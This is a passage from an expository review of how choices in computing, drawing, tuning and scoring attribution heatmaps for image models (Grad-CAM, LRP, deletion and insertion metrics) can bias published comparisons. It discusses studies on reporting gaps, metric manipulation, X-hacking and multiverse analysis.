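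This test shows that a researcher can choose how to combine heads without looking at any maps. The coefficients also stay the same for every new example, so the researcher can't adjust them for a particular figure. Because the test used text, it doesn't show which heads to use in a vision transformer.

### What 175 papers reported

To find out how often authors describe these choices, Wall and colleagues searched for papers published since 2021 that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 from several leading computer-vision and machine-learning venues and one open-access journal. After screening these by hand and adding some earlier work that the papers relied on, they had 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer. They sorted these by the source cited for the method.

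| Source cited for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or relatives designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A transformer version that the authors used, or their own justification | 26 | 15% |
| A transformer version, without saying that they used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| None | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own version and the other 13 adopted one of those. Wall and colleagues did not count how many of the 175 papers specified each choice. They checked the choices individually only in the 13 papers with their own version, which were the best described. Even among these, five did not make clear where the method read the network, and five did not make clear how it combined heads or tokens. Three were unclear about how they treated the classification token, although according to the supplement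 one of them removed it. Two were unclear about which output the gradients referred to. At least eight of the 13 papers left one or more of these choices unclear.

The audit measured reporting and did not test whether any map was faithful. Some authors may have used well-defined code they did not describe, and the sample leaves out many venues. A missing detail also doesn't show that anyone tried several maps and kept the best. But readers of most of these papers couldn't tell which of the possible maps was shown, or how many others the authors had seen. Of the papers audited, 135 used Grad-CAM only to produce pictures, so no score based on the maps could have exposed a poor choice.

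Missing details also affect comparisons between methods. In a 2021 paper, Chefer and colleagues introduced a new explanation method for transformers and compared it with a version of Grad-CAM based on the last layer's attention, which they described as "the best way we found" to apply Grad-CAM. Beating this version doesn't show that the new method would beat other versions of Grad-CAM. Three later papers in the audit adopted the same version.

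Wall and colleagues don't recommend one version over the rest. They ask authors to state:

- the layer and the place within it
- the output whose gradient they take
- what they do with the classification token and any other token that has no position in the image
- how they combine heads, tokens and layers
- how they turn the scores back into a picture.

Authors who are short of space can cite a paper that specifies all of this, but the original Grad-CAM paper does not, and a link to a software library alone is not enough. Wall and colleagues also ask reviewers to treat "Grad-CAM on a ViT" as an incomplete description. These rules would make a map reproducible, but readers would still not know how many other maps the authors had looked at, since a fully specified map can still be the best-looking of 156.

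### From scores to colours

The researcher must then draw the method's scores as an image. The 196 scores from ViT-B/16 form a 14 by 14 grid, and each covers a patch of 256 pixels. Copying each score across its patch leaves visible squares. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring scores into smooth contours that may seem to follow the object, although it adds no information about the model.

The next choice is whether to keep the signs. With absolute values, a pixel that counts strongly against the label looks as bright as one that counts strongly for it. This is reasonable if the question is which pixels matter at all, but it can hide differences between methods. Murphy and Shrestha found that their eight methods looked more alike in maps of absolute values than in signed maps.

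Colour scaling can make a weak map look strong. Suppose a researcher applies occlusion to two models, using an image with five patches. Hiding patch C lowers the first model's score for "dog" by 0.80 and the second model's by only 0.04. The second model's other attributions are also one-twentieth of the first's. The table shows each patch's raw attribution and its brightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (the brightest colour).

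| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map, raw | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Second map, raw | 0 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| First map, shared scale | 0 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Second map, shared scale | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Either map, scaled to its own maximum | 0 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Either map, clipped and then scaled | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

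On a shared colour scale, the second map is almost black, which correctly shows that hiding any one patch barely affects the second model. Scaling each map to its own maximum makes the two identical.

The last row adds clipping, which lowers every attribution above a chosen percentile to the value at that percentile. Clipping at the 75th percentile, which is the attribution of patch D, makes C and D equally bright. If the researcher then hides every patch with brightness below 50, the clipped map shows four patches, while the unclipped one shows only C. A deletion score computed from the raw attributions would be the same for both maps, so readers could not use it to decide which one to trust.

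A common variant subtracts the map's minimum before dividing by its range. This can turn an almost uniform map into one with a clear focus. For example, on a scale of 0 to 100, attributions of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 become 0, 50, 100, 50 and 0.

Scaling each map separately makes sense for showing which part of one image mattered most, since a faint map would otherwise be unreadable, but it misleads readers who compare the strength of maps across images or models. Rao and colleagues therefore used one scaling factor for all the AggAtt pictures of a given method, so a faint picture in their figure indicates weak attribution.

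Murphy and Shrestha stated the colour range for their heatmaps of simple functions of two variables. It runs from −*b* to *b*, where *b* is the largest absolute value shown or 0.10, whichever is greater. The minimum of 0.10 prevents a map with tiny values from filling the whole colour scale. They gave no range for their maps of ImageNet photographs, where readers would need it to compare one map's strength with another's. Cohen-Wang and colleagues stated in a caption that they had divided each head's attention weights by that head's maximum. A reader who knows this won't take a bright colour to mean that the head had large weights.

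### Principles for drawing a map

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, proposed four principles for displaying attributions:

- Graphical integrity: brightness should be proportional to attribution, and positive and negative attributions should look different.
- Coverage: most of the important attribution should be visible.
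- Morphological clarity: the highlighted features should have a clear form instead of looking like noise.
- Layer separation: viewers should be able to see both the map and the image beneath it.

They also recommended labelling each map with the class it explains, the model's score for that class, and the meaning of the colours.

The first two principles conflict because a few pixels often have far larger attributions than the rest. In a photograph of a fireboat, the 500 pixels with the largest attributions held only 7.7 per cent of the total, yet a proportional display showed little else. Showing 75 per cent of the positive attribution meant including pixels with as little as one twenty-fifth of the maximum. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, such a pixel has a level of about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile raised it to about 50, which is visible, but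 made the top 1 per cent of pixels indistinguishable from one another.

Morphological clarity can also conflict with accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues filled small holes in the highlighted areas and removed stray specks, but warned that a model might be using a texture that looks like noise. Cleaning the map would then erase part of the explanation. For layer separation, they drew only the outlines of the most important regions, which kept the image clear but hid differences in attribution within each region.

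They tested these choices with five ophthalmologists, who examined photographs of retinas for damage caused by diabetes. Two of the doctors assessed each photograph and then compared two displays of the same attributions. On 87 photographs, they preferred the proportional display by about two to one over a clipped display, which set attributions below the 30th percentile to zero and capped those above the 95th. The doctors said the clipped display highlighted irrelevant features more often, while the proportional one missed important features more often. On another 51 photographs, they preferred outlines to the clipped display, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed important features more often.

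The example printed in the paper differed from the overall result. Both doctors who assessed that retina preferred the clipped display, because the proportional one missed or underplayed the features they needed for a diagnosis. Sundararajan and colleagues also reported the overall result, so readers could see that the example was not typical. They concluded that their clipping had been too aggressive and suggested letting viewers adjust it with a slider.

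A slider would help a doctor find faint features, but the doctor could also adjust it until the map agreed with the diagnosis. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that optimising a display for such agreement would encourage confirmation bias. Their clipped map of the printed retina also highlighted a notch in the photograph, which is not a sign of disease. They suggested that one make of camera might have taken many of the photographs of certain kinds of case, and that the network had learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor might well consider the notch irrelevant and prefer a display without it, but anyone checking the model for faults would need to see it.

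## How selection and tuning add up

A researcher can both select images and tune settings for the same figure. The two habits reinforce each other, because each extra setting the researcher tries is another chance to get a clear map from an image whose earlier maps were muddled.

### Ten settings on fifty images

Suppose a method's maps look clear only by luck, 5 per cent of the time. With one fixed setting, 50 random images yield 2.5 clear maps on average. The chance of getting at least six, enough for a typical figure, is about 4 per cent.

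Now suppose the researcher tries ten settings on each image and keeps the best map. An image fails only if all ten maps are muddled. If the settings succeed or fail independently, the share of images with at least one clear map is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

That is about 20 of the 50 images, enough to fill three six-image figures. With only one setting, the researcher would have needed to draw about 400 images to find as many.

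Tuning also makes an otherwise honest caption misleading. "We drew 50 images at random and judged 20 of the maps clear" would be true, but it suggests that 40 per cent of the method's maps are clear, eight times the real rate. To work out the real rate, readers would need to know that the researcher computed 500 maps and that about 25 were clear, some of them for the same image.

As with random seeds, most of this gain comes from choosing a setting separately for each image. If the researcher had to use one setting for all 50 images, the best of the ten would give only about five clear maps on average.

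The calculation assumes that the results under the ten settings are independent, but similar settings often produce similar maps. If the ten settings fall into three groups, and the maps within each group always look alike, the researcher has effectively made only three attempts.

| Independent attempts per image | Share of images with a clear map | Clear images out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 20.1 |
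| 5 | 23% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 14% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 10% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5 |

Even three independent attempts are enough, on average, to fill the figure. The more the maps differ across ten settings, the more independent attempts those settings amount to. Occlusion patches one pixel apart, like those Bansal and colleagues compared, would count as little more than one attempt.

Images also differ in difficulty. Suppose a tenth of them give a clear map half the time, and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 5 per cent, but only about five in 50 images can ever give a clear map, so ten settings cannot produce 20 clear ones. The gain can also be larger than the formula gives if the settings suit different images, for example if small patches work for small objects and large patches for large ones. If no two settings worked on the same image, ten settings would give 25 clear images.

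In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 classifiers to measure the gain from choosing settings on the same data used to report accuracy. Each search compared 30 random combinations of settings. On CIFAR-10, the same combination was best on the test images and on a separate set in nearly half of the searches, and choosing on the test images raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. They explain that the trials were highly correlated, so the effective number was much smaller than 30. However, each search chose one combination for a whole dataset, which leaves less room for luck than choosing one for each image.

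### A tuned method against untuned rivals

Tuning distorts a comparison if only one method benefits from it. Suppose methods A and B each independently give a clear map 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how many of 50 images would favour each method.

| Settings tried per image | Only A is clear | Only B is clear |
|---|---|---|
| One for each method | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Ten for A, one for B | 19.1 | 1.5 |
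| Ten for each method | 12.0 | 12.0 |

In the middle row, A appears to win about 13 times as often as B, although the methods are equally good. Choosing the images at random does not remove this bias, because a random set of six would still have, on average, about 2.4 clear maps for A and 0.3 for B.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training AI systems by reward, describes a rival method as an experimental control. It recommends tuning the rival with at least as much care and computing power as the new method, and stating the budget.

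In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to set the parameters of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for each layer of VGG16. The search used 64 random ImageNet images and aimed to improve the same three scores that the researchers later reported. They ran rival attribution methods from a standard software library, and in describing the set-up they mention tuning only their own method.

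The best version of Zhang and colleagues' method scored 0.67 for sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map is, while the best rival scored 0.49. That version's maps also changed less when the researchers added small amounts of noise to the image. The faithfulness results are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues define that score as a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report 1.46 for their method and 2.24 for LIME.

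These results support the claim that a search can improve LRP's scores. They don't show that LRP is better than Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, because those methods might also have improved with a search. The main comparison also leaves out the winning LRP rule at ordinary settings, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the search rather than the rule.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a fairer procedure. It tunes both its new method and LIME with 200 trials each on a validation set, separate from the data used for the final results. The two methods still aren't equally flexible, because the new one has four parameters to tune and LIME has one. Several other methods in the comparison ran with their default settings.

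*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) notes that most gradient and Grad-CAM-style methods have no parameters to tune, while methods that hide parts of the image often benefit most from tuning. It also warns that researchers chose the usual defaults for ordinary networks, so those defaults may not suit adversarially trained ones. Keeping a competing method at its defaults can therefore put it at a disadvantage, even when the researcher does so to be fair.

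Readers often cannot tell from a published paper whether its comparison had this problem. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 73 per cent of the papers it surveyed discussed tuning the proposed model, but details of how the competing models were tuned were largely missing. Some researchers may have tuned the competing models without reporting it.

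*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) examined papers in graph learning, which studies data such as molecules and citation networks. It compared the scores these papers gave for rival methods with scores already published elsewhere. Of the papers analysed, 67.1 per cent included at least one result significantly worse than a published one for the same method. In 38.5 per cent of cases, using the better score closed at least half of the gap to the best known result. Poor tuning is one possible cause, but some of the scores may come from incompatible tests, and a paper that lists many rivals has more chances to include a weak result.

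Fregonara and colleagues' data show that the small gain from tuning one model on the test data can change a ranking. On MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, the language model DeBERTa scored 86.23 per cent and RoBERTa 85.96 per cent when the researchers chose both models' settings on separate data. Choosing RoBERTa's settings on the test sentences raised its score to 87.13 per cent, which would have put it first if DeBERTa's settings had still been chosen on separate data. When DeBERTa was given the same advantage, it scored 87.22 per cent and stayed ahead. Across five benchmarks, giving every model this advantage never changed the winner.

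### Rankings that depend on the test

A researcher can also choose the settings in which to compare methods. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight attribution methods in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using six networks, four image collections and two ways of removing pixels. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

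When only the network changed, 2 of 18 pairs of rankings were strongly correlated. When only the image collection changed, 5 of 18 were. When the least relevant pixels were removed first instead of the most relevant, none of the nine pairs was strongly correlated. Rankings were much steadier across training stages of the same network.

This gives the inventor of a new method many chances to find a test on which the method ranks first. The rankings may all be correct, since a method can be more faithful for one network than for another. The mistake is to report one favourable combination as evidence that the method is better in general.

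Some choices matter less. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) tried three realistic combinations of settings for each of three high-ranking attribution methods, and most tests found no significant change in the scores. One noise setting did significantly change how complex and stable the maps were. The scores covered many images, so they can hide changes in individual maps.

### A grid of defensible choices

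A multiverse analysis measures how far a conclusion depends on such choices. The researcher lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination and reports how the results vary. Three studies examined this kind of flexibility in explanations other than image heatmaps, so their percentages do not apply to attribution maps.

The largest grid comes from *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026). The paper studies circuits, which are sets of connections inside a network that are supposed to explain one of its behaviours. It tests GPT-2 small, an early language model, on working out who receives something in a sentence. For example, after "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna".

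Mahale varied seven choices: the objective for finding the circuit, the method for disabling connections, the altered text used for comparison, the evaluation metric, the rule for the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from published software, and the plan was public before the main run. The plan allowed for 18,480 combinations, but one objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule.

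A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arose and how many components it involved. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the chance that two combinations picked at random give different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *n*_c is the number of combinations that give statement *c*, and *N* is the total. If six of ten combinations gave "early layers" and four gave "late layers", *F* would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53.

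| What Mahale compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Full statements | 73.2% |
| Full statements, with the same metric | 59.4% |
| Location only | 57.3% |
| Location only, with circuits of the same size | 27.1% |

The metric mattered more than any other single choice, but fixing it left most of the disagreement. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference. The two most common statements contradicted each other. One, from 41.1 per cent of combinations, placed the behaviour in many components of the early layers. The other, from 28.5 per cent, placed it in a few components of the late layers. An analyst who preferred either answer could have found thousands of defensible combinations to support it.

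When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the full statements disagreed for 27.5 per cent of pairs, against 42.3 per cent for random circuits, so the circuits were not arbitrary. The result covers only one small model and one task. The flip rate also gives every combination equal weight, whereas real analysts probably favour a few popular ones and would agree more often.

The grid suggests that fixing lambda alone may not make attribution maps consistent if the layer, blur and colour scale can still vary. It cannot show how often conclusions from the maps would change. To measure that, a researcher would need to turn the map for every combination of settings into a statement, such as "most of the positive attribution falls on the dog", using the same rule each time. The 156 maps that Wall and colleagues drew would be a starting point, but they all come from one photograph of a terrier.

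### Variation from the evaluation itself

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many separate features. To judge how understandable a feature is, researchers have one language model describe what it responds to and another test how well the description predicts its activity. They often use the resulting scores to compare designs of autoencoder.

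van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model writing the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For all four scores they tested, and on both language models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the autoencoder's design did. For one score on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent and the design for less than 7 per cent. These shares are approximate, because the researchers tested at most 267 features per condition and did not run every combination of choices.

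Much of the instability was again not visible in the average scores. On the smaller model, the average of the steadiest score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But for three of the four scores, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as they would by chance.

A researcher who prints the ten highest-scoring attribution maps might face the same problem if the score depends on a random step, as it does with LIME. The researcher could check for this by repeating that step and seeing whether the same images score highest. The 59 per cent figure does not apply to attribution maps, because they do not need one language model to write a description and another to grade it.

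### Choosing the model for its explanation

Besides selecting images and tuning settings, a researcher can change the model itself. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) is named after the practice of searching through models of acceptable accuracy for one whose explanation suits the analyst. This is possible because equally accurate models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out.

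Sharma and colleagues tested this on 23 tabular datasets using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the table's columns. They trained a standard model at its default settings and noted which column mattered most. They then let automated software try other models for an hour and looked for more accurate ones in which that column was not among the top three.

They found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For roughly another third, almost every more accurate model qualified. In a heart disease dataset, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a person's height. The accuracy requirement was fairly low, since the models only had to beat an untuned model.

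A search that aimed for both accuracy and the desired explanation was faster. It found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets within an hour, and for 14 of those in under six minutes. In a longer test on 92 important columns, every attempt failed for 20 of them.

The search's success depends on redundancy between columns. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one model can rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second, but if every column is independent of the others, changing the explanation reduces accuracy. Neighbouring pixels usually carry similar information, so image models may be very susceptible to X-hacking, but Sharma and colleagues did not test any.

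X-hacking matters when researchers train their own model and use its maps to draw conclusions about the world, such as which part of a brain scan indicates a disease. Each model's map could be faithful to that model, and the conclusion could still depend on which model the researchers chose. X-hacking is not possible when the question is why a specific model made a decision, because the model is already fixed.

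Sharma and colleagues presented no cases of X-hacking in published research. To help detect it, they suggest that a reviewer train many plausible models, plot the range of explanations and see where the published one falls. An extreme position would be a warning sign, though not proof of misconduct. A reviewer could do the same for an attribution map by computing it under every defensible setting. But having all these maps would also make it easier to find a flattering one. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns of this risk when AI systems generate the alternative analyses.

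## Replacing the eye with a metric, and how metrics are tuned in turn

Choosing a metric in advance removes much of the bias that cherry-picking introduces. A program can compute a deletion score for every image in a test set, so nobody selects which images count, and the score doesn't depend on how attractive a map looks.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used deletion to distinguish between maps that looked similar. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and tested it on 116 scans. In malignant cases, most of the methods that explain one particular label highlighted the lesion, so a doctor would have had little reason to prefer one map over another. Yet their deletion scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447 (lower is better), compared with 0.512 when patches were removed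 in random order. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, but a map can still be faithful to a model that is often wrong.

But a metric has its own settings, and researchers have no correct map to check them against. Someone who tries several settings and reports the most favourable one is also cherry-picking. Readers may find this harder to notice because the result is a number that covers the whole test set.

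### The settings inside a deletion score

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, list four choices that anyone computing a faithfulness score of this kind has to make:

- Patch size: how many pixels to remove at each step. Small patches need many runs of the model and can confuse it with scattered specks, while large ones give a coarse curve.
- Replacement value: what to put in place of the removed pixels, such as black, random noise or a blurred copy of the image.
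- Aggregation: how to turn the curve into one number. Some researchers take the area under it. Others take the correlation between each patch's attribution and the change in the model's output.
- Normalisation: how to rescale the attributions beforehand. Stretching the scale leaves their order, and so the area, unchanged, but taking absolute values can move a strongly negative pixel from last place to first.

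The replacement value is especially hard to choose because no value is neutral. Suppose a network labels a handwritten 1, white on black, with a probability of 0.95. It relies on the white stroke and also on the empty space at the upper left, where another stroke would turn the digit into a 7. One map ranks the stroke's pixels highest, and another ranks the empty space highest. The invented numbers below show the network's output after replacing each map's highest-ranked pixels.

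| Replacement | Map that favours the stroke | Map that favours the empty space |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| White | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The network uses both the white stroke and the black empty space. A deletion test that paints pixels black leaves the empty space unchanged, so it scores the map of the stroke higher. A test that paints pixels white leaves the stroke unchanged, so it scores the map of the empty space higher.

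Perturbation methods such as occlusion also have a replacement value, and they tend to score better when it matches the metric's. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested maps for programs trained to play Atari games. Its insertion test started from a screen of solid black or random noise and measured how quickly the program's estimate of its prospects recovered. Higher scores were better. On Pac-Man, occlusion with black squares scored 3.08 when the test started from black, but 0.54 when it started from noise, which was worse than the 0.85 for random maps. Occlusion with grey squares scored 2.98 when the test started from noise, but fell to about the level of random maps when it started from black.

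### Making a chosen method win

Wickstrøm and colleagues set out to change the result of a comparison using only settings that are common in the literature. They compared LRP, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by hiding random sets of regions. They scored the three methods on 1,000 MNIST digits, where lower scores were better. Switching the replacement from uniform noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first.

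| Method | Noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They define two forms of manipulation. Let *F*(*e*, *a*) be the metric's score for a map *e* under setting *a*, and let *A* be the set of settings that other researchers would accept. Intra-manipulation improves one method's score in isolation:

choose *a* in *A* to maximise *F*(*e*ₘ, *a*)

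Inter-manipulation improves the favoured method *m* relative to its rivals:

choose *a* in *A* to maximise *F*(*e*ₘ, *a*) − Σ *F*(*e*ᵣ, *a*), summed over the rivals *r*

For a metric where lower is better, the signs are reversed. The gain can come from improving the favoured method's score, worsening the others' scores, or both. Wickstrøm and colleagues allowed three patch sizes, three replacement values and normalisation on or off, giving 18 combinations, and always used the area under the curve.

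Intra-manipulation lowered LRP's score from 25.20 to 7.86 on MNIST and from 129.61 to 41.48 on ImageNet. Much of the drop may come from how the scores are calculated, because they seem to add up the model's outputs over all the steps instead of averaging them. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 56 takes 14, which would roughly halve the total even if the curve kept its shape. Dividing by the number of steps turns 25.20 into 0.90 and, if the search settled on the largest patches, 7.86 into 0.56, which is a smaller but still clear improvement. Either way, comparing 7.86 with a rival method's published 23.94 would be misleading.

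Inter-manipulation avoids this problem because every method gets the same setting. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, the researchers could make any of the three methods rank first. On MNIST, they could make LRP or plain gradients rank first. On Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet, plain gradients stayed first whichever method they tried to favour. However, the lead over KernelSHAP on ImageNet shrank from about 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent, small enough for an author to call the two equal.

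The experiment shows what a determined researcher could do with three methods, but Wickstrøm and colleagues don't identify any published comparison that someone steered in this way. Other evidence suggests that settings often matter less. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) changed the replacement value in insertion and deletion tests, and removed either single pixels or small regions. They report rank correlations between 0.775 and 0.966 across these versions, and concluded that settings had only a limited effect on rankings. Even with correlations this high, two closely ranked methods could swap places, which matters because an author introducing a method usually wants to beat one close rival.

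### Averaging the rank over every setting

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The researcher scores all the methods under every acceptable setting, ranks them each time, and averages each method's rank:

*r*ₘ = (1/*N*) Σ *R*ₘ(*a*)/*M*

Here *N* is the number of settings and *M* is the number of methods. *R*ₘ(*a*) runs from 0 for the method with the lowest score to *M* − 1 for the highest. With three methods, each setting contributes 0, 0.33 or 0.67. For a deletion score, a low average is good.

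In the two settings in the MNIST table, LRP ranks last and then first, which gives it an average score of 0.33, where lower is better. Plain gradients do best with 0.17, and KernelSHAP scores 0.50. Over the full set of MNIST settings, however, LRP did best with 0.22 and plain gradients did worst with 0.41. The ranking therefore depends on which settings are chosen, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier.

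Across all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41. By chance, each of the three methods would score about 0.33, so LRP and KernelSHAP are hardly distinguishable from each other or from chance. The measure was more informative on ImageNet, where plain gradients came last with 0.41, even though they had the best score under the standard settings and after all three attempts at inter-manipulation. They must have done badly under other settings, which suggests that the search missed settings that would have put another method first.

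The procedure multiplies the computing time by the number of settings, and adding or dropping a method changes the rank of every other method. Its main advantage is that a favourable setting carries only 1/18 of the weight.

### Tuning the method on the score it reports

Researchers can also keep the metric fixed and adjust the method until it scores well. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) tuned their method this way and also checked the tuning. The method, FAMPE, nudges an image towards a different label while accumulating gradients from many altered copies. Each copy combines the image's low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, with its high frequencies, which carry edges and textures. The parameter alpha weights the low frequencies, and 1 − alpha weights the high frequencies.

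On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, the worst of 11 alpha values gave insertion scores 19 to 36 per cent lower than the best. The best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across the networks, with no obvious pattern. With alpha chosen separately for each network, FAMPE beat its closest rival, AttEXplore, on four networks and matched it on the fifth. Yavari and colleagues chose these alphas on the same 1,000 photographs they used for the comparison. That probably inflated the results only slightly, because they used the same alpha for every photograph on a given network, and on those four networks the neighbouring values also beat AttEXplore.

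They then added a selector that picks alpha separately for each image. It computes a rough map for each of the 11 alpha values, using a twentieth of the usual gradient calculations, and scores each map with an insertion test shortened from 101 steps to 11. It then uses the highest-scoring value for the final map. The selector found the best alpha for only 26 to 53 per cent of images, depending on the network, but it usually avoided the bad ones. The average insertion score across networks rose from 0.425 to 0.460.

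Yavari and colleagues warn that this gain is "not by itself independent evidence of a better explanation", because the selector looks for a high insertion score and the final test measures the same score. Suppose the score depends partly on faithfulness and partly on a quirk, such as how the network reacts to a half-finished picture. Picking the highest of 11 scores then favours both faithful maps and maps that score well because of the quirk, and both kinds also score well on the longer test. Choosing the settings on separate images would not remove this problem, because the quirk is part of the metric.

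They therefore checked the maps against boxes annotators had drawn around the objects. The table gives the insertion score and the share of attribution inside the boxes.

| Network | Insertion, one alpha | Insertion, alpha per image | In the box, one alpha | In the box, alpha per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.531 | 0.554 | 0.765 | 0.757 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.358 | 0.405 | 0.714 | 0.715 |
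| VGG-16 | 0.291 | 0.334 | 0.687 | 0.692 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.442 | 0.476 | 0.622 | 0.655 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 0.662 | 0.667 |

Insertion improved significantly on all five networks. This share and the Pointing Game, each measured on the five networks, gave ten comparisons of localisation. Choosing alpha per image significantly improved localisation in three of them (two on MaxViT-T, one on VGG-16), significantly worsened it in one (on Inception-v3), and made no clear difference in the other six. Deletion scores got very slightly worse on three networks and better on the other two.

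So the selector may have improved the maps for MaxViT-T, but for Inception-v3 it raised the score without any sign of a better map. The boxes can't show for certain whether a map improved, because a faithful map may highlight something outside the box. Yavari and colleagues recommend one alpha per network as the default, and advise anyone who tunes a method on insertion to check it with an independent measure.

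Researchers had tuned on the reported metric before. Huber and colleagues observed that people often adjust the settings of perturbation methods by hand until the maps look reasonable. To avoid this, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them using the insertion test they later reported. Even so, no method did well on all four versions of the test.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, which compares 17 methods on 20 metrics, made the opposite choice and tuned its methods by eye, on the grounds that this is common practice and avoids biasing the scores. That is a fair reason if the scores are the evidence, but once a method has been tuned by eye, the appearance of its maps can no longer count in its favour.

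### When metrics disagree

Reporting several metrics is an obvious safeguard, but they often conflict. In the image results of *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, LRP ranked first of 17 methods on one faithfulness metric and between 11th and 16th on the other ten, so reporting only the favourable metric would have made it look like the best method. For four methods, including occlusion and gradient times input, metrics meant to capture the same quality agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27 per cent of tests. For three others, including KernelSHAP, they did so in a large majority of tests.

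To deal with conflicts between metrics, the benchmark ranks the methods on each metric, then reports each method's average rank and the spread of its ranks, so that readers can see when an average conceals a conflict. This weights every metric equally, but several of the 11 faithfulness metrics are variants of deletion, so a method suited to deletion is credited several times for the same strength.

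Agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee that they are good either. The benchmark's three complexity metrics, which are meant to measure how concise and understandable a map is, almost always agreed. But they also rated Grad-CAM's compact blobs as more complex than many maps that look like scattered specks. They share this flaw because all three are computed from individual pixels, without regard to whether the highlighted pixels touch.

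Some conflicts between insertion and deletion have an identifiable cause. Vandersmissen and Oramas noticed that broad, smooth maps tended to do better on insertion and sparse ones on deletion. A convolutional network responds to connected regions, so restoring a whole region helps it recognise an object, while removing scattered pixels efficiently disrupts recognition. To test this, they blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and changed nothing else. Insertion scores improved markedly and deletion scores got slightly worse. On ROAD, a version of deletion that fills gaps using the neighbouring pixels, blurring moved SmoothGrad from last to third of eight methods.

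The improvement may be real, since blurred maps may better describe a network that uses regions. But blurring takes one line of code, and an author who tries it can report either insertion with the blur or deletion without it.

Vandersmissen and Oramas also argued that insertion and deletion rate maps in opposite ways, because the two scores were negatively correlated across images, at −0.64 to −0.72. This evidence is weaker, because differences in difficulty between photographs could produce the correlation even if both metrics ranked maps of the same photograph in the same order. If a network recognises a photograph easily, its output stays high for most of both tests, which gives a good insertion score and a bad deletion score.

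### Maps that know nothing about the model

One way to test a metric is to give it a map that cannot be an explanation. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues did this in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, using three dummy methods: random numbers, an edge filter, and a smooth bright spot in the middle of every picture. They ranked these alongside nine real methods on 14 metrics, using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10.

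None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies poorly. Two versions of deletion ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, probably because random removal spreads damage over the whole image, so the network soon fails to recognise anything. One metric, which measures whether the model's output rises steadily as more important pixels appear, ranked the central spot first or last depending on the dataset.

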